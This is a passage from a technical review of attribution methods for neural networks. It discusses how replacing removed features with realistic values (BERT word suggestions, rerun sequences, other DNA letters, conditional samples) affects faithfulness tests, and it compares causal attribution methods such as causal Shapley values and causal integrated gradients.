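They traced much of the disagreement to the average probability of the original class as random segments are replaced, from none to all. A high value means that the fill-in does little to disrupt the classification. The choice of fill-in changed this value by 0.188 on average, compared with 0.074 for the number of segments, 0.055 for the classifier and 0.037 for the shape of the segments. The diffusion model had the highest values, which agrees with the finding of Chang and colleagues that generative fill-ins preserve the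 correct class when random pixels are missing. Content from other photographs did badly. Each piece is natural on its own but conflicts with the image around it.

This number also limits what the test can reveal. Call it R, and suppose it is 0.8. A perfect map could then lower the average output by 0.8 compared with random removal if the most important segments go first, but could raise it by only 0.2 if they go last. Blücher and colleagues therefore add the two improvements:

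$$(R - A_{\text{most}}) + (A_{\text{least}} - R) = A_{\text{least}} - A_{\text{most}}$$

where A is the average output for each order of removal. R cancels, and the number of different rankings falls to 7, with disagreements only between neighbouring methods low in the list. The variance of LRP's score across the 40 versions drops from about 0.011 to 0.0005. The fill-in still affects both averages, so the combined measure isn't completely independent of it, but the improvement is large.

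By the combined measure, with 25 segments and cv2 as the fill-in, Shapley values came first with 0.47, followed by LRP with 0.35, *PredDiff* with 0.33, the gradient with 0.25 and integrated gradients with 0.23. Blücher and colleagues conclude that methods that remove features are more faithful to the model than methods that score single pixels. But the test may favour Shapley values, because it measures faithfulness by how well a method predicts the effect of removing segments, and Shapley values are averages of such effects. Their lead doesn't depend on sharing the test's fill-in, since they still came first, with 0.40, when they used a different one.

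A high R can also be a misleading sign of reliability, because R stays high both when the fill-in leaves the classifier undisturbed and when it restores the evidence that the tester meant to remove. A fill-in model that recreated every deleted segment exactly would have the highest R and make every map look the same.

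## Studies of text, time series, genomes and tables

Filling in a deleted feature can restore the evidence a tester wanted to remove. This is an even bigger problem in text than in photographs, because language models are very good at guessing a missing word.

### Guessing the missing word

The simplest way to score a word is to delete it or overwrite it with a fixed symbol, and record how the output changes. Both edits usually leave a sentence nobody would write. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a film review that reads "It's also, clearly, great fun." A classifier calls it positive with probability 0.979. Overwriting the second comma with a padding symbol, which normally fills out short inputs, lowers this to 0.890. Measured as weight of evidence, the comma scores 2.5, although it has nothing to do with how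 good the film is. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to the unfamiliar input, since networks tend to be less confident about inputs unlike their training data.

Their alternative, input marginalisation, is conditional sampling for words. It uses BERT, a language model that learned to guess hidden words from the words on both sides. BERT gives every word w in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap, and the method averages the classifier's output over all of them:

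$$p(y \mid x_{\setminus i}) = \sum_{w} p(y \mid x_{\setminus i}, w)\; p_{\text{BERT}}(w \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

For example, BERT gives "not" a probability of 0.002 in the comma's place. Substituting it would cut the probability of a positive review to 0.457, but because "not" is so unlikely there, it lowers the average by only about 0.001.

BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries. Skipping entries with a probability below 0.00001 leaves 791 per gap on average and hardly changes the scores. A review of 20 words still takes nearly 16,000 runs of the classifier, compared with 20 for deletion.

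Kim and colleagues tested the scores on film reviews in which people had tagged individual words. Words tagged as neutral scored 0.053 on average with input marginalisation, compared with 0.175 for overwriting words with the padding symbol. Input marginalisation also did best in a pixel-flipping test for words, which replaced the highest-scoring words with BERT's suggestions.

The scores depend on the language model as well as on the classifier. Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews and left the classifier unchanged. The score of "film" in one review then fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and the score of "movie" in another fell from 0.631 to 0.321, because BERT now gave these words a higher probability in reviews.

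*Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) had proposed nearly the same method a few months earlier. It uses the plain difference in probability and draws 100 replacements per word from BERT. Its main example is the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". Its methods gave "forced" a high score, but five others, including deletion, did not. Deleting "forced" leaves the review clearly negative, whereas BERT sometimes replaces it with "warm" or "beautiful", and the classifier then labels the review positive.

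This doesn't clearly make deletion wrong. Deletion compares "forced" with no word at all, while Harbecke and Alt compare it with words that might have appeared in its place. Part of the high score comes from how strongly "warm" affects the classifier, much as a generated background can add feathers to a picture of a lake.

Harbecke and Alt measured how far their scores agree with those from deletion. The average correlation was 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for film reviews and 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The low correlation for grammaticality makes sense, because deleting a word often makes a sentence ungrammatical, which is what that classifier is meant to detect. These correlations don't show which scores are better, and Harbecke and Alt say that no general test exists. They also warn that BERT's suggestions are sometimes ungrammatical,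 or grammatical but senseless for the task.

### The same word comes back

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) reproduced Kim and colleagues' results and then tested deleting the word and closing the gap, a baseline the original comparison lacked. They ran two versions of the flipping test, in which lower values are better. One deletes the highest-scoring words, and the other replaces them with BERT's best guess.

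| Data and attribution method | Test deletes words | Test uses BERT's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, input marginalisation | 0.473 | 0.492 |
| Film reviews, deletion | 0.424 | 0.507 |
| Sentence pairs, input marginalisation | 0.391 | 0.282 |
| Sentence pairs, deletion | 0.251 | 0.333 |

Each method performs best when the test removes words the same way the method does, just as Shapley values for photographs perform best when they use the same fill-in as the test. The original evidence for input marginalisation came from the version of the test that favours it.

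Pham and colleagues therefore turned to tests without this bias. In one, they removed the 10% of words with the highest attribution scores from the film reviews and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6% with deletion scores and to 76.2% with input marginalisation scores, so the words that deletion ranked highest were slightly more informative. But this was the only significant difference in six comparisons of this kind, and one such result could easily be chance. The study gives only a weak reason to prefer deletion and no reason to prefer input marginalisation.

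The main objection is that predictable words, like predictable pixels, score close to zero. Let q be the probability that BERT puts the original word back, and let m be the classifier's average output for all the other suggestions. With plain differences in probability, the word's score is

$$f(x) - \big[\,q f(x) + (1 - q)\, m\,\big] = (1 - q)\,\big(f(x) - m\big)$$

A word's score can therefore never exceed 1 − q, whatever the classifier does. In a sentence about people preparing hot air balloons for takeoff, BERT restores "hot" with probability q = 0.9997, so the word's score cannot exceed 0.0003. Pham and colleagues found that BERT's best guess was the original word for about 49% of the words in film reviews, 60% in sentence pairs and 65% in longer passages. The average probability of these correct guesses was between 0.81 and 0.86.

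Leaving the original word out of the average wouldn't help much. All other words together have a probability of only 0.0003 in place of "hot", so the new sentences would be as odd as the ones the method was meant to avoid.

Pham and colleagues wanted to know which words the classifier uses, and the low score for "hot" is wrong for that purpose. They suggest removing whole phrases such as "hot air balloons" instead, so that a missing word can't be guessed from the rest of its phrase.

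They also doubt that deletion needs a remedy, because deleting one word lowered classifiers' accuracy by only 1.1 to 4.9 percentage points. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since accuracy reflects only changes of label. Replacing the comma with the padding symbol changed no label but still gave the comma a score of 2.5.

Realistic replacements seem more useful when many words are missing. LIME removes about half the words at a time, which lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. When Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill these gaps, LIME's scores improved slightly but consistently in tests with retraining. The scores did not agree better with the words people highlighted.

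### What an unfamiliar input reveals about the random seed

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that, for a single trained network, replacing a word is unambiguously what changed the output. They therefore find the usual criticism of unfamiliar inputs too weak, namely that we can't tell whether a fall in confidence comes from the missing word or from the strangeness of the sentence.

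Their own argument is about what people expect from an explanation. Suppose a network learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary, and we score each word by replacing it with a mask symbol. Every score then depends on the network's output for the mask symbol. The network was not trained on that symbol for this task, so the output depends largely on random starting weights and other technical choices. But a reader expects the score to reflect what the network learned from the dictionary.

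Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words, using ten networks for each combination of two architectures and two datasets. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and used the drop in accuracy to measure how unfamiliar the resulting text was. Accuracy dropped least when words were hidden from the network's attention or replaced with the mask symbol. Averaging over replacements suggested by a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

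That last result may have a cause other than unfamiliar sentences. If a language model rewrites 80% of a film review, the new review may be fluent and express the opposite opinion. A good classifier should then change its answer, and the change would appear as a loss in this experiment.

Their remedy is to add copies of the sentences in each training batch, with 50% to 95% of the words missing and the original labels kept. This lowered accuracy on ordinary sentences by 0.7 points, raised it on incomplete ones by up to 22.9 points, and nearly erased the differences between ways of removing words.

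The explanations then looked worse by the usual measures. For example, when the researchers searched at random for words whose removal lowers a network's confidence, the drop they could achieve was up to 24 points smaller. They conclude that some of the earlier success came from confusing the network with strange inputs. The remedy has to be applied before deployment, because retraining a network that is already in use produces a different network, and the explanations would then describe the new one.

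### Prompts and answers

Large language models remove one source of error, because the model we want to explain can also supply the replacements. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score the token at position μ of a prompt p by how much it raises the probability of the response r:

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_w B(w)\, P(r \mid p \text{ with } w \text{ at position } \mu)}$$

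B(w) is the probability that token w stands at that position, given the rest of the prompt. A language model predicts only from left to right, but Bayes' rule makes it possible to take the later tokens into account:

$$B(w) \propto P(w \mid p_{<\mu})\; P(p_{>\mu} \mid p_{<\mu}, w)$$

A candidate token is likely if the model gives it a high probability after the earlier tokens and also gives the later tokens a high probability after it. The method doesn't need a second model, whose probabilities might differ, as BERT's did for the word "film". It requires access to the model's probabilities, which a chat window doesn't provide, and it sums over the whole vocabulary for every token in the prompt.

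Predictable words still get low scores. Since the original token is one of the candidates, the sum is at least B(p_μ) P(r | p), so A_μ can't exceed −log B(p_μ). If the model gives a token 99% probability based on its context, the token scores at most 0.01, however much the answer depends on it. Shilpika and colleagues also compute the entropy at each position, which measures the model's uncertainty about the missing token. A low score with low entropy may only mean that the rest of the prompt makes the token predictable.

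*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) notes that TokenSHAP, an existing Shapley method, omits words, which often breaks the grammar and makes the model's responses erratic. One version of the paper's own method, ConceptX, instead uses another language model, GPT-4o mini, to replace a word with a neutral substitute that fits the sentence. The substitute is supposed to carry little meaning, so GPT-4o mini shouldn't return the original word. But the scores then depend on GPT-4o mini's choice of neutral substitute.

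When a language model generates text, some of its inputs are its own earlier outputs. If it translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the words "Le chien est" help it predict "noir". Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied integrated gradients to a language model's short answers to 120 questions. The model's own words received 29% of the attribution and the words of the question 25%.

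Nguyen warns against concluding from such a map that the prompt mattered little. The prompt influenced the first words of the answer, which influenced the next ones. If the map highlights the words just before a false statement in a summary, the source document may still have caused the error, because it influenced those words.

We can avoid part of this problem by keeping the generated words in place and giving credit only to the prompt. For a single word such as "noir", this measures the prompt's direct effect and leaves out its effect through the earlier words "Le chien est". Nguyen also describes scoring a whole answer by adding up the log-probabilities of all its words, which includes the prompt's effect on the earlier words.

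None of these choices accounts for the dependence between words in the prompt, which share a topic as pixels share a light source. The methods of Nguyen and of Shilpika and colleagues solve different problems, and both problems arise in a long answer to a predictable prompt.

### When an output becomes the next input

The same feedback occurs in networks that forecast a time series by using each prediction as the next input. The numbers in a file normally don't affect one another, but here the network creates a causal link between its inputs.

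Suppose a network predicts each second's speed as 0.9 times the speed one second earlier. If we raise one input by 10 and feed the network's predictions back in as its later inputs, its prediction five seconds later rises by 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.9. If we hold all later inputs at their recorded values, that prediction doesn't change, and we would conclude that the input had no effect on it.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues handle this by running each sequence again after the intervention:

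1. Take every training sequence up to the moment of the intervention.
2. Write the chosen value α into the chosen input in all of them, and leave the earlier inputs unchanged.
3. Run the network, append its output as the next input, and repeat until the moment of interest.
4. Calculate the means and covariances of the inputs in these simulated sequences, and insert them into the Taylor formula for the average output.

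The fourth step seems unnecessary. One reason for using the Taylor formula was to avoid running the network on the whole training set. By this stage we have already run it on the whole set, so we could average the outputs directly and avoid the approximation error.

The procedure has to start again for each value α and each input. To limit the work, Chattopadhyay and colleagues estimate how far back an output depends on the inputs and ignore any inputs before that.

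Chattopadhyay and colleagues tried the method on public flight data from NASA. A recurrent network learned to continue a flight's trajectory from its own predictions, and its outputs depended on roughly the last 20 seconds. In one flight, the pilot couldn't brake in time after landing on a slippery runway. They explained the network's output for sideways acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown and found strong effects of sideways and forward acceleration, pitch and roll in the preceding seven seconds, which they say agrees strongly with the report based on the flight recorder. The map of effects for a normal flight showed no particular structure. With integrated gradients, the maps for the two flights differed less.

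This is encouraging, but it compares only two flights, by eye. The incident report describes what happened to the aircraft, not which inputs the network used, so a map could match the report and still misdescribe the network. The contrast between the flights might also simply reflect extreme readings, which tend to get large causal scores because the baseline is an average over the input's whole range. A stronger test would use many landings of a simulated aircraft with known equations.

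### DNA letters and their neighbours

In genomics, gradients raise a problem even without a hidden common cause. Networks usually receive each DNA letter as four numbers, one each for A, C, G and T, which always add up to 1. An A, for example, is (1, 0, 0, 0). But the gradient for C describes how the network's output would change if we added a little C while keeping the whole A, a combination that no genome contains.

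Suppose one network computes 2A at some position, and another computes 2A + 5(A + C + G + T − 1). The extra term is zero for every real letter, so the two networks give the same output for real DNA. But their slopes are (2, 0, 0, 0) and (7, 5, 5, 5), and someone looking at the second set could think that every letter at this position matters a lot.

In 2023, Majdandzic and colleagues identified this as a source of noise in attribution maps for genomic networks. They correct for it by subtracting the average of the four slopes at each position, which turns both sets of slopes into (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5). This works because the four numbers always add up to 1. By contrast, the example of the two identical pixels with weights of 10 and −8 relied on a regularity in the photographs, which a new photograph could break.

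Even after the correction, a slope may still mispredict the effect of a real mutation, because changing an A to a C is a full step and the network's output may curve sharply in between. We can avoid slopes by running the network with each of the three other letters at each position. This takes 3,000 runs for a sequence of 1,000 letters, which is much less compute than input marginalisation needs.

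Nearby variants that people inherit together are harder to deal with. They affect a different kind of model, which predicts a trait or disease from the variants each person carries. If two variants always occur together, like the two identical pixels, we can't tell from either marginal or conditional scores which one affects the trait.

Conditional scores can also hide an important region because they divide the credit equally among variants that always occur together. Suppose there are 20 such variants, and one of them has an effect of 1. Each gets a conditional Shapley value of 0.05. An unrelated variant with an effect of 0.1 would then rank above all 20, although the region's total effect is ten times as large.

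Even a slightly imperfect link makes the causal variant hard to find. Take a study in which the causal variant's estimated effect is, on average, 10 standard errors from zero, far beyond the usual threshold of about 5.5. A neighbour with no effect of its own and a correlation of r with the causal variant will average 10r standard errors. The chance that the neighbour looks stronger is approximately

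$$P(\text{neighbour ranks first}) = \Phi\!\left(-10\sqrt{\frac{1 - r}{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 1.3% for r = 0.9 but 24% for r = 0.99. With dozens of close neighbours, the causal variant may well not rank first. A network trained on the same people has the same evidence, so a high attribution score is better understood as pointing to a region than to a variant.

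### A loan and a list of genes

Chen and colleagues compared marginal and conditional Shapley values on two tables. For the first, they trained a logistic regression on data from the lender LendingClub to predict whether an applicant would default. They ranked each applicant's features by their contribution to the predicted risk, replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one after another, and recorded the change in the predicted log odds of default. The log odds fell much faster with the marginal ranking.

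In this model, setting feature i to its average lowers the log odds by exactly β_i(x_i − μ_i), which is also the feature's marginal Shapley value. No other ranking could have beaten the marginal Shapley ranking, whatever the data, so the experiment doesn't show how well marginal scores would do with a more complicated model. It also doesn't show what a real applicant should do, because earning more might change that person's savings too.

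The second test used measurements of gene activity from patients with leukaemia. Chen and colleagues chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of their activity plus noise, so the correlations between genes were realistic and the true causes were known. They fitted a Lasso regression, ranked the genes by average absolute Shapley value and counted how many of the 40 appeared near the top. They found more of the 40 with conditional Shapley values than with marginal ones, however far down the ranking they counted.

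One likely reason is that Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. A dropped causal gene has a marginal score of zero, so it ties with hundreds of irrelevant genes. But its conditional score isn't zero if it is correlated with a gene the model kept.

Chen and colleagues then replaced Lasso with Elastic Net, which also penalizes the squares of the weights and so tends to spread weight across correlated genes. Marginal scores for Elastic Net recovered more causal genes than marginal scores for Lasso, and about as many as conditional scores for Lasso. Fitting Elastic Net took seconds, but estimating the quantities needed for the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop.

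For this purpose, the choice of model can replace conditional sampling. Chen and colleagues didn't report conditional scores for Elastic Net, so we don't know whether combining the two would help further. They also simulated the response as a plain sum, which suits both linear models, and chose the causal genes at random. In a real disease, the causal genes might belong to tightly linked groups, and spreading the credit would then also give credit to many of their harmless neighbours.

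In health data from 25,535 people, Chen and colleagues also found that body mass index received a conditional score even though their linear model didn't use it. The model predicted death within five years. They suggest using such scores to check whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature, but add that an ordinary correlation analysis could do the same.

### What a realistic replacement costs

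| Data | Realistic replacement | Cost | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words suggested by a language model | About 791 runs per word with BERT | The original word often comes back. |
| Time series with feedback | The sequence as the network continues it after the edit | Every training sequence again for each value of each input | The network may predict badly after an unusual value. |
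| DNA letters | One of the other three letters | Three runs per position | The new sequence may still be unlike any real one. |
| Linked variants | Variants drawn together, as people inherit them | A model of inheritance in the population | Variants that always occur together get the same credit. |
| Tables | Values that are likely given the other columns | Six hours for the linear model of 1,000 genes | The estimate may assume the wrong distribution. |

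The amount of computation a replacement needs is a poor guide to how far we can trust it. Substituting another DNA letter takes the least computation of any replacement in the table, yet it is among the most reliable because we know exactly which letters exist. Running a sequence again takes much more, but it reproduces the feedback exactly, since the network generates the later inputs. For text and tables, a second model usually has to estimate what belongs in the gap, and its mistakes become part of the scores. Chen and colleagues' estimates, for instance, took six hours to produce and assume that gene activity is normally distributed.

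More computing can improve such estimates, but it can't separate the effects of two variants that everyone in a study inherits together. Separating them requires new data, either from a population in which recombination has split the variants or from cells in which a laboratory has changed only one of them.

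## Methods that model the shared cause, and how they were tested

When analysts can't tell from the data alone which feature matters, they may still know something about the causes, such as which genes regulate which, or that the season affects the temperature and not the other way round. Several methods let them supply this knowledge as a causal graph. Others allow for unmeasured causes, or make the features independent before scoring them.

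### One label for each group of features

To compute Heskes and colleagues' causal Shapley values, an analyst sorts the features into groups, puts the groups in causal order and labels each group by whether its members depend on each other because of a hidden common cause or mutual influence. The analyst doesn't need to know the whole causal graph.

Let S be the features that someone has set, and S̄ the features that need new values. The new values come from

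$$p(x_{\bar S} \mid do(x_S)) = \prod_{\tau\ \text{hidden cause}} p(x_{\tau \cap \bar S} \mid x_{pa(\tau)}) \; \prod_{\tau\ \text{mutual influence}} p(x_{\tau \cap \bar S} \mid x_{pa(\tau)},\, x_{\tau \cap S})$$

where τ runs over the groups and x_pa(τ) holds the features in the groups that influence τ. The two products differ only in x_{τ∩S}, the members of the same group that someone has set. With a hidden common cause, the sampler ignores these values, because setting one feature tells us nothing about its neighbours. With mutual influence, it takes them into account.

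Suppose the season comes first, temperature and humidity form the next group, and we have set the season to December and the temperature to 13 °C. The sampler draws the humidity from all December days if we label the weather group with a hidden common cause, but only from December days with about 13 °C if we label it with mutual influence. The two pixels on the car door form a single group. Once we have set the first pixel to red, the second is red with probability 0.5 under the hidden common cause label and 0.82 under the mutual influence label.

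Heskes and colleagues tried this on daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. They trained a boosted-tree model on seven features: the number of days since January 2011, two numbers for the position in the year, and the temperature, felt temperature, wind speed and humidity. They compared 10 October and 3 December 2012. The temperatures were 13 and 13.27 °C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals, which is low for October and high for December.

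Marginal Shapley values explained both days in nearly the same way, almost entirely by temperature. Causal Shapley values gave credit to both season and temperature, and differed between the two days. The asymmetric version, which always places causes before their effects, gave most of the credit to season. Nobody knows the right answer, so the comparison shows what the methods do but not which is more accurate. Heskes and colleagues consider the causal scores the most natural explanation and say that user studies should test this.

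Even a correct label doesn't prevent off-support inputs. In this example, a cosine and a sine encode the position in the year, and Heskes and colleagues labelled them as having a hidden common cause. That seems right, since the date determines both. With that label, though, the sampler may keep the cosine for 1 January and draw the sine for 1 April, and no date has both. The sampler also assumes that all features follow a normal distribution. A normal distribution with the same spread as the cosine would put about one draw in six outside the range from −1 to 1.

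For the weather group they chose mutual influence, though they admitted they didn't know how to represent the relations between these features. Wind, temperature and humidity surely also share hidden causes, such as a passing cold front. The formula allows only one label per group, so it can't represent a mixture of mutual influence and shared causes.

### A network with links between its inputs

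An ordinary network has no connections from one input to another, so setting one input can't change the rest. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* adds such connections wherever the causal graph has an arrow. For example, socioeconomic status affects a person's education and job, and all three affect income. With the added connections, we can ask how much of the predicted income depends on status directly and how much through education and job. The paper suggests using this to check for unfairness.

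Training alternates between two phases:

1. Keep the links fixed and train the rest of the network on the recorded inputs.
2. Replace every input that has a cause among the other inputs by the value that the links predict for it. Train the whole network on these values, with a penalty on the squared difference between predicted and recorded inputs.

The paper compares the resulting total effects with those calculated from the causal graph. The table gives the average error for each of four methods, so lower is better.

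| Data | Integrated gradients | Chattopadhyay and colleagues' causal scores | Causal Shapley values | Network with linked inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with three features | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Fuel consumption of cars | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Lung disease | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Proteins in cells | 1.05 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

In the simulation, removing the links doubled the error from 0.04 to 0.08 for the feature that acts only through others, and left it unchanged for the feature that causes no other input. This is good evidence that the links work as intended. The lead on lung disease is weak evidence, because the error of 0.54 has a spread of 0.33.

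The comparison is also a little unfair to causal Shapley values, which split an indirect effect among several features by design and so can't equal the total effect. Nobody knows the true graph for the cars, so the researchers drew one from their own knowledge and checked each arrow by asking GPT-3.5. The new method received the same graph, so a wrong arrow would distort its results and the supposed right answer in the same way.

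The method assumes that the graph has no hidden common causes. To see why this matters, suppose someone wrongly draws an arrow from the first pixel of the car door to the second, and the network outputs the second pixel. The fitted link makes the second pixel red 82% of the time if the first is red and 18% of the time if it is blue. The method then gives an effect of 0.64 for changing the first pixel from blue to red, although repainting that spot would not change the output.

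### Integrated gradients along the arrows

Causal Shapley values become slow with many features. Heskes and colleagues used seven, whereas a cell has thousands of active genes. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, adapt the much faster integrated gradients instead. For every feature with causes in the graph, they train a function s_j that predicts the feature from those causes. The remainder, h_j = x_j − s_j, is the part that the causes don't explain. The score of feature i is then

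$$R_i = \int_0^1 g_i\, \frac{dh_i}{dt}\, dt \;+\; \sum_{j} \int_0^1 g_j\, \frac{\partial s_j}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - b_i)\, dt$$

where g_i is again the slope of the model's output in the direction of feature i, and j runs over the features that i causes. The first term credits the feature for the part of its value that its causes don't explain. The second credits it for moving other features. A longer version of the formula follows effects over two arrows.

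Despite its name, the method follows the same straight line from the baseline to the input as ordinary integrated gradients. It therefore runs the model on the same inputs, including any that are off-support, and differs only in how it divides the credit.

For the model f = x₂, with input (1, 1), baseline (0, 0) and a correlation of 0.9 between the features, the scores depend on the causal arrows. With an arrow from x₁ to x₂, the function s₂ is 0.9x₁, so x₁ scores 0.9 and x₂ scores 0.1. With the arrow reversed, or with no arrow, x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1. If the two features are pixels with a hidden common cause, wrongly drawing an arrow from x₁ to x₂ gives x₁, which the model doesn't use, twice its conditional Shapley value of 0.45.

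Michiels and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with 100 to 1,000 features. They ranked the features by score and compared this ranking with the true effects of setting each feature and letting the change spread through the graph. The agreement was nearly perfect for features without causes of their own. Causal Shapley values came close but took hours instead of minutes, and ordinary integrated gradients did much worse. Each feature had independent noise, so the test contained no hidden common causes.

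The gene test used Dyngen, a program that simulates gene activity in single cells, to simulate 10,000 cells and 2,548 genes, including 48 transcription factors, which switch other genes on or off. A network learned to predict how far each cell had developed, and the task was to find the transcription factors that drive this development. On a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and the best possible ranking scores 100, causal integrated gradients scored about 98, higher than any competing method.

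That result is less surprising than it looks, because only this method received the true regulatory network. The factors to be found sit near the top of that network, and the method moves credit upwards. Michiels and colleagues anticipated the objection that the network alone could explain the scores. Cells pass through six transitions, each driven by different factors, while the network is the same for all cells. Causal integrated gradients ranked the right factors significantly higher in all six transitions, the related method DeepSHAP in two, and ordinary integrated gradients in none. The scores from causal integrated gradients therefore depend on the individual cell as well as the network.

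They also damaged the part of the graph that contains the driving factors and repeated the test:

| Damage to the graph | 25% of arrows | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| False arrows added | 96 | 95 | 94 |
| True arrows removed | 93 | 90 | 70 |
| True arrows reversed | 79 | 62 | 51 |

False arrows do little harm, probably because the function s_j learns to ignore a supposed cause that doesn't help to predict the feature. But a false arrow between two features that share a hidden common cause does help with the prediction, as the example f = x₂ shows, so the method will use it.

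The last test used real blood cells, some of which a laboratory had treated with interferon-β, a protein that triggers defences against viruses. A neural network with 6,941 genes as inputs learned to recognize the treated cells. The true regulatory network is unknown, so Michiels and colleagues took their arrows from a database and removed 399 of the 12,136 to eliminate loops. Their method ranked the transcription factors that respond to the treatment much higher than DeepSHAP and ordinary integrated gradients did. But only 34% to 52% of its ten highest-ranked genes clearly changed their activity after treatment, depending on the type of cell, compared with 94% to 100% for the other two methods.

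Michiels and colleagues explain that their method finds the regulators, whereas the other methods find the genes that the regulators switch on. The results fit this explanation, although any method that favours transcription factors in general would also do well on the first comparison. Ordinary integrated gradients would be better for a biologist looking for a marker of treatment.

They acknowledge that a better choice of s_j cannot fix the problem of a confounder missing from the graph, and say that the confounder's effect ends up in the remainder and so in the feature's direct score. A missing confounder can also distort the indirect effects. Suppose raising x₁ by 1 raises x₂ by 0.3, but a hidden common cause increases the slope in the data to 0.9. A function trained to predict x₂ from x₁ will learn 0.9, so x₁ gets three times the indirect credit it deserves. In a related check, they removed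 one of a feature's two causes from the graph, and the typical error of the indirect effects rose from about 29% to between 74% and 79%.

### Every smallest change that alters the decision

Scores are not the only way to explain a decision. A rejected applicant may prefer a list of the smallest changes that would have led to a different result. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, compute such lists from a definition of causes by Halpern and Pearl. A set of features is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

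1. The features have the values in question and the outcome occurs.
2. The outcome would be different if these features had other values while certain other features, called the contingency, stayed as they are.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

In their example, a network classifies a loan applicant as high risk. The applicant has a high income, high expenses and a negative cash flow, but no unsecured debt and no guarantor. Each feature is either on or off, and an equation determines it from the other features and unobserved background factors. If the expenses were low, the risk score would drop from 0.66 to 0.41, below the threshold of 0.5, so high expenses are a cause. Correcting the cash flow alone isn't enough, because in this applicant's circumstances the equations then switch the unsecured debt on. Correcting the cash flow while holding the debt at its actual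 value does change the classification, so the negative cash flow is also a cause.

When we search for causes, we can change each feature, hold it fixed or let it respond. With n features, these three roles give 3ⁿ combinations, or 23 trillion for 28 features. To avoid checking them one by one, Strobel and colleagues take each candidate cause, leave the roles of the other features open and calculate an interval that must contain every possible output. If the whole interval is on one side of the threshold, they can decide all these combinations at once. Otherwise they choose a role for one more feature and calculate again.

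They prove that this search always ends, finds all the actual causes and no others, and gives the smallest contingency for each. With a limit of 180 seconds, it finished every run with up to 28 features, and median times ranged from 3.6 to 34.5 seconds. A third of the runs failed at 30 features and all failed at 34. Checking every combination worked only up to 20 features. The size of the neural network hardly mattered. When they searched only for causes with at most eight features, the method finished almost all runs with up to 38 features and some with 56.

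Treating the features as unrelated produced 59% more causes but found only a third of the correct ones. Of the sets found this way, 74% changed the outcome but contained a smaller set that would have been enough. We should expect this from the definition, because the contingency may include all the remaining features, which amounts to editing the file. The equations mainly let smaller sets change the outcome, because changing one feature can change others.

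Strobel and colleagues also examined a network that flags American households for a review of their food assistance, taking the equations from the federal rules. For 11 flagged households, the explanations found with the equations were complete but long, with a median of 23 causes. Without the equations, the median was 50, and 14.9% of the causes found were spurious under the equations.

Hidden common causes do little harm to this method if the equations are right. It explains one case at a time and keeps all background factors as they were, so changing one feature doesn't change another just because they share a cause. But someone who learns the equations from data could mistake a shared cause for a direct effect of one feature on another, and the proof guarantees only that the answer follows from the equations.

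### When the hidden cause also affects the outcome

Replacing the model's output with the real outcome makes hidden causes much harder to deal with. In 2022, Jung and colleagues introduced do-Shapley values, which use the average of the real outcome Y after someone has set the features in S:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

These averages have to come from an experiment or from a calculation on recorded data, because we can't rerun the world as we can a network. Jung and colleagues studied when the calculation from recorded data is possible and checked their estimates on simulated data.

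If two features share a hidden cause that affects the outcome only through them, and neither feature causes the other, the backdoor formula can still estimate each feature's effect on the outcome. The formula then uses the recorded outcome in place of the model's output.

If a feature always equals the outcome, it may cause the outcome or share a hidden cause with it, and no calculation can show which.

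More generally, causal theory lets us calculate every v(S) if no chain of hidden common causes connects a feature to anything that feature directly causes. The data must also contain the combinations of values used in the calculation, so no two pixels can always match.

An instrumental variable can help when a hidden cause affects both a feature and the outcome. Such a variable changes the feature, is unrelated to the hidden cause, and affects the outcome only through the feature. Sun and colleagues (2024) use instrumental variables to retrain the model before computing attributions.

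Suppose richer people buy more vitamin pills and live longer, but the pills have no effect on lifespan. A shop sends discount coupons to random people. Let the number of pills be X = Z + U and the lifespan be Y = U, where Z is the coupons and U is wealth, both with mean 0 and variance 1. An ordinary regression of Y on X gives the pills a weight of ½. If we first predict X from the coupons and then regress Y on the predictions, the weight is 0, because people with coupons buy more pills but don't live longer.

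The two regressions are useful for different purposes. The ordinary one explains half of the variation in lifespan and the retrained one explains none, so an insurer would use the ordinary one. The retrained model's attribution of 0 therefore wouldn't describe how the insurer sets its prices.

### Independent coordinates

If we don't know the causes, we can still turn dependent features into independent ones, score those, and divide the scores among the original features. Du, Roeder and Wasserman proposed this in 2025 under the name Disentangled Feature Importance. They point out that several common measures of importance count only what a feature adds to all the others. If f = x₂ and the correlation between x₁ and x₂ is 0.9, x₂ gets credit for 0.19 of the output's variance and x₁ for none, so neither gets credit for the remaining 0.81.

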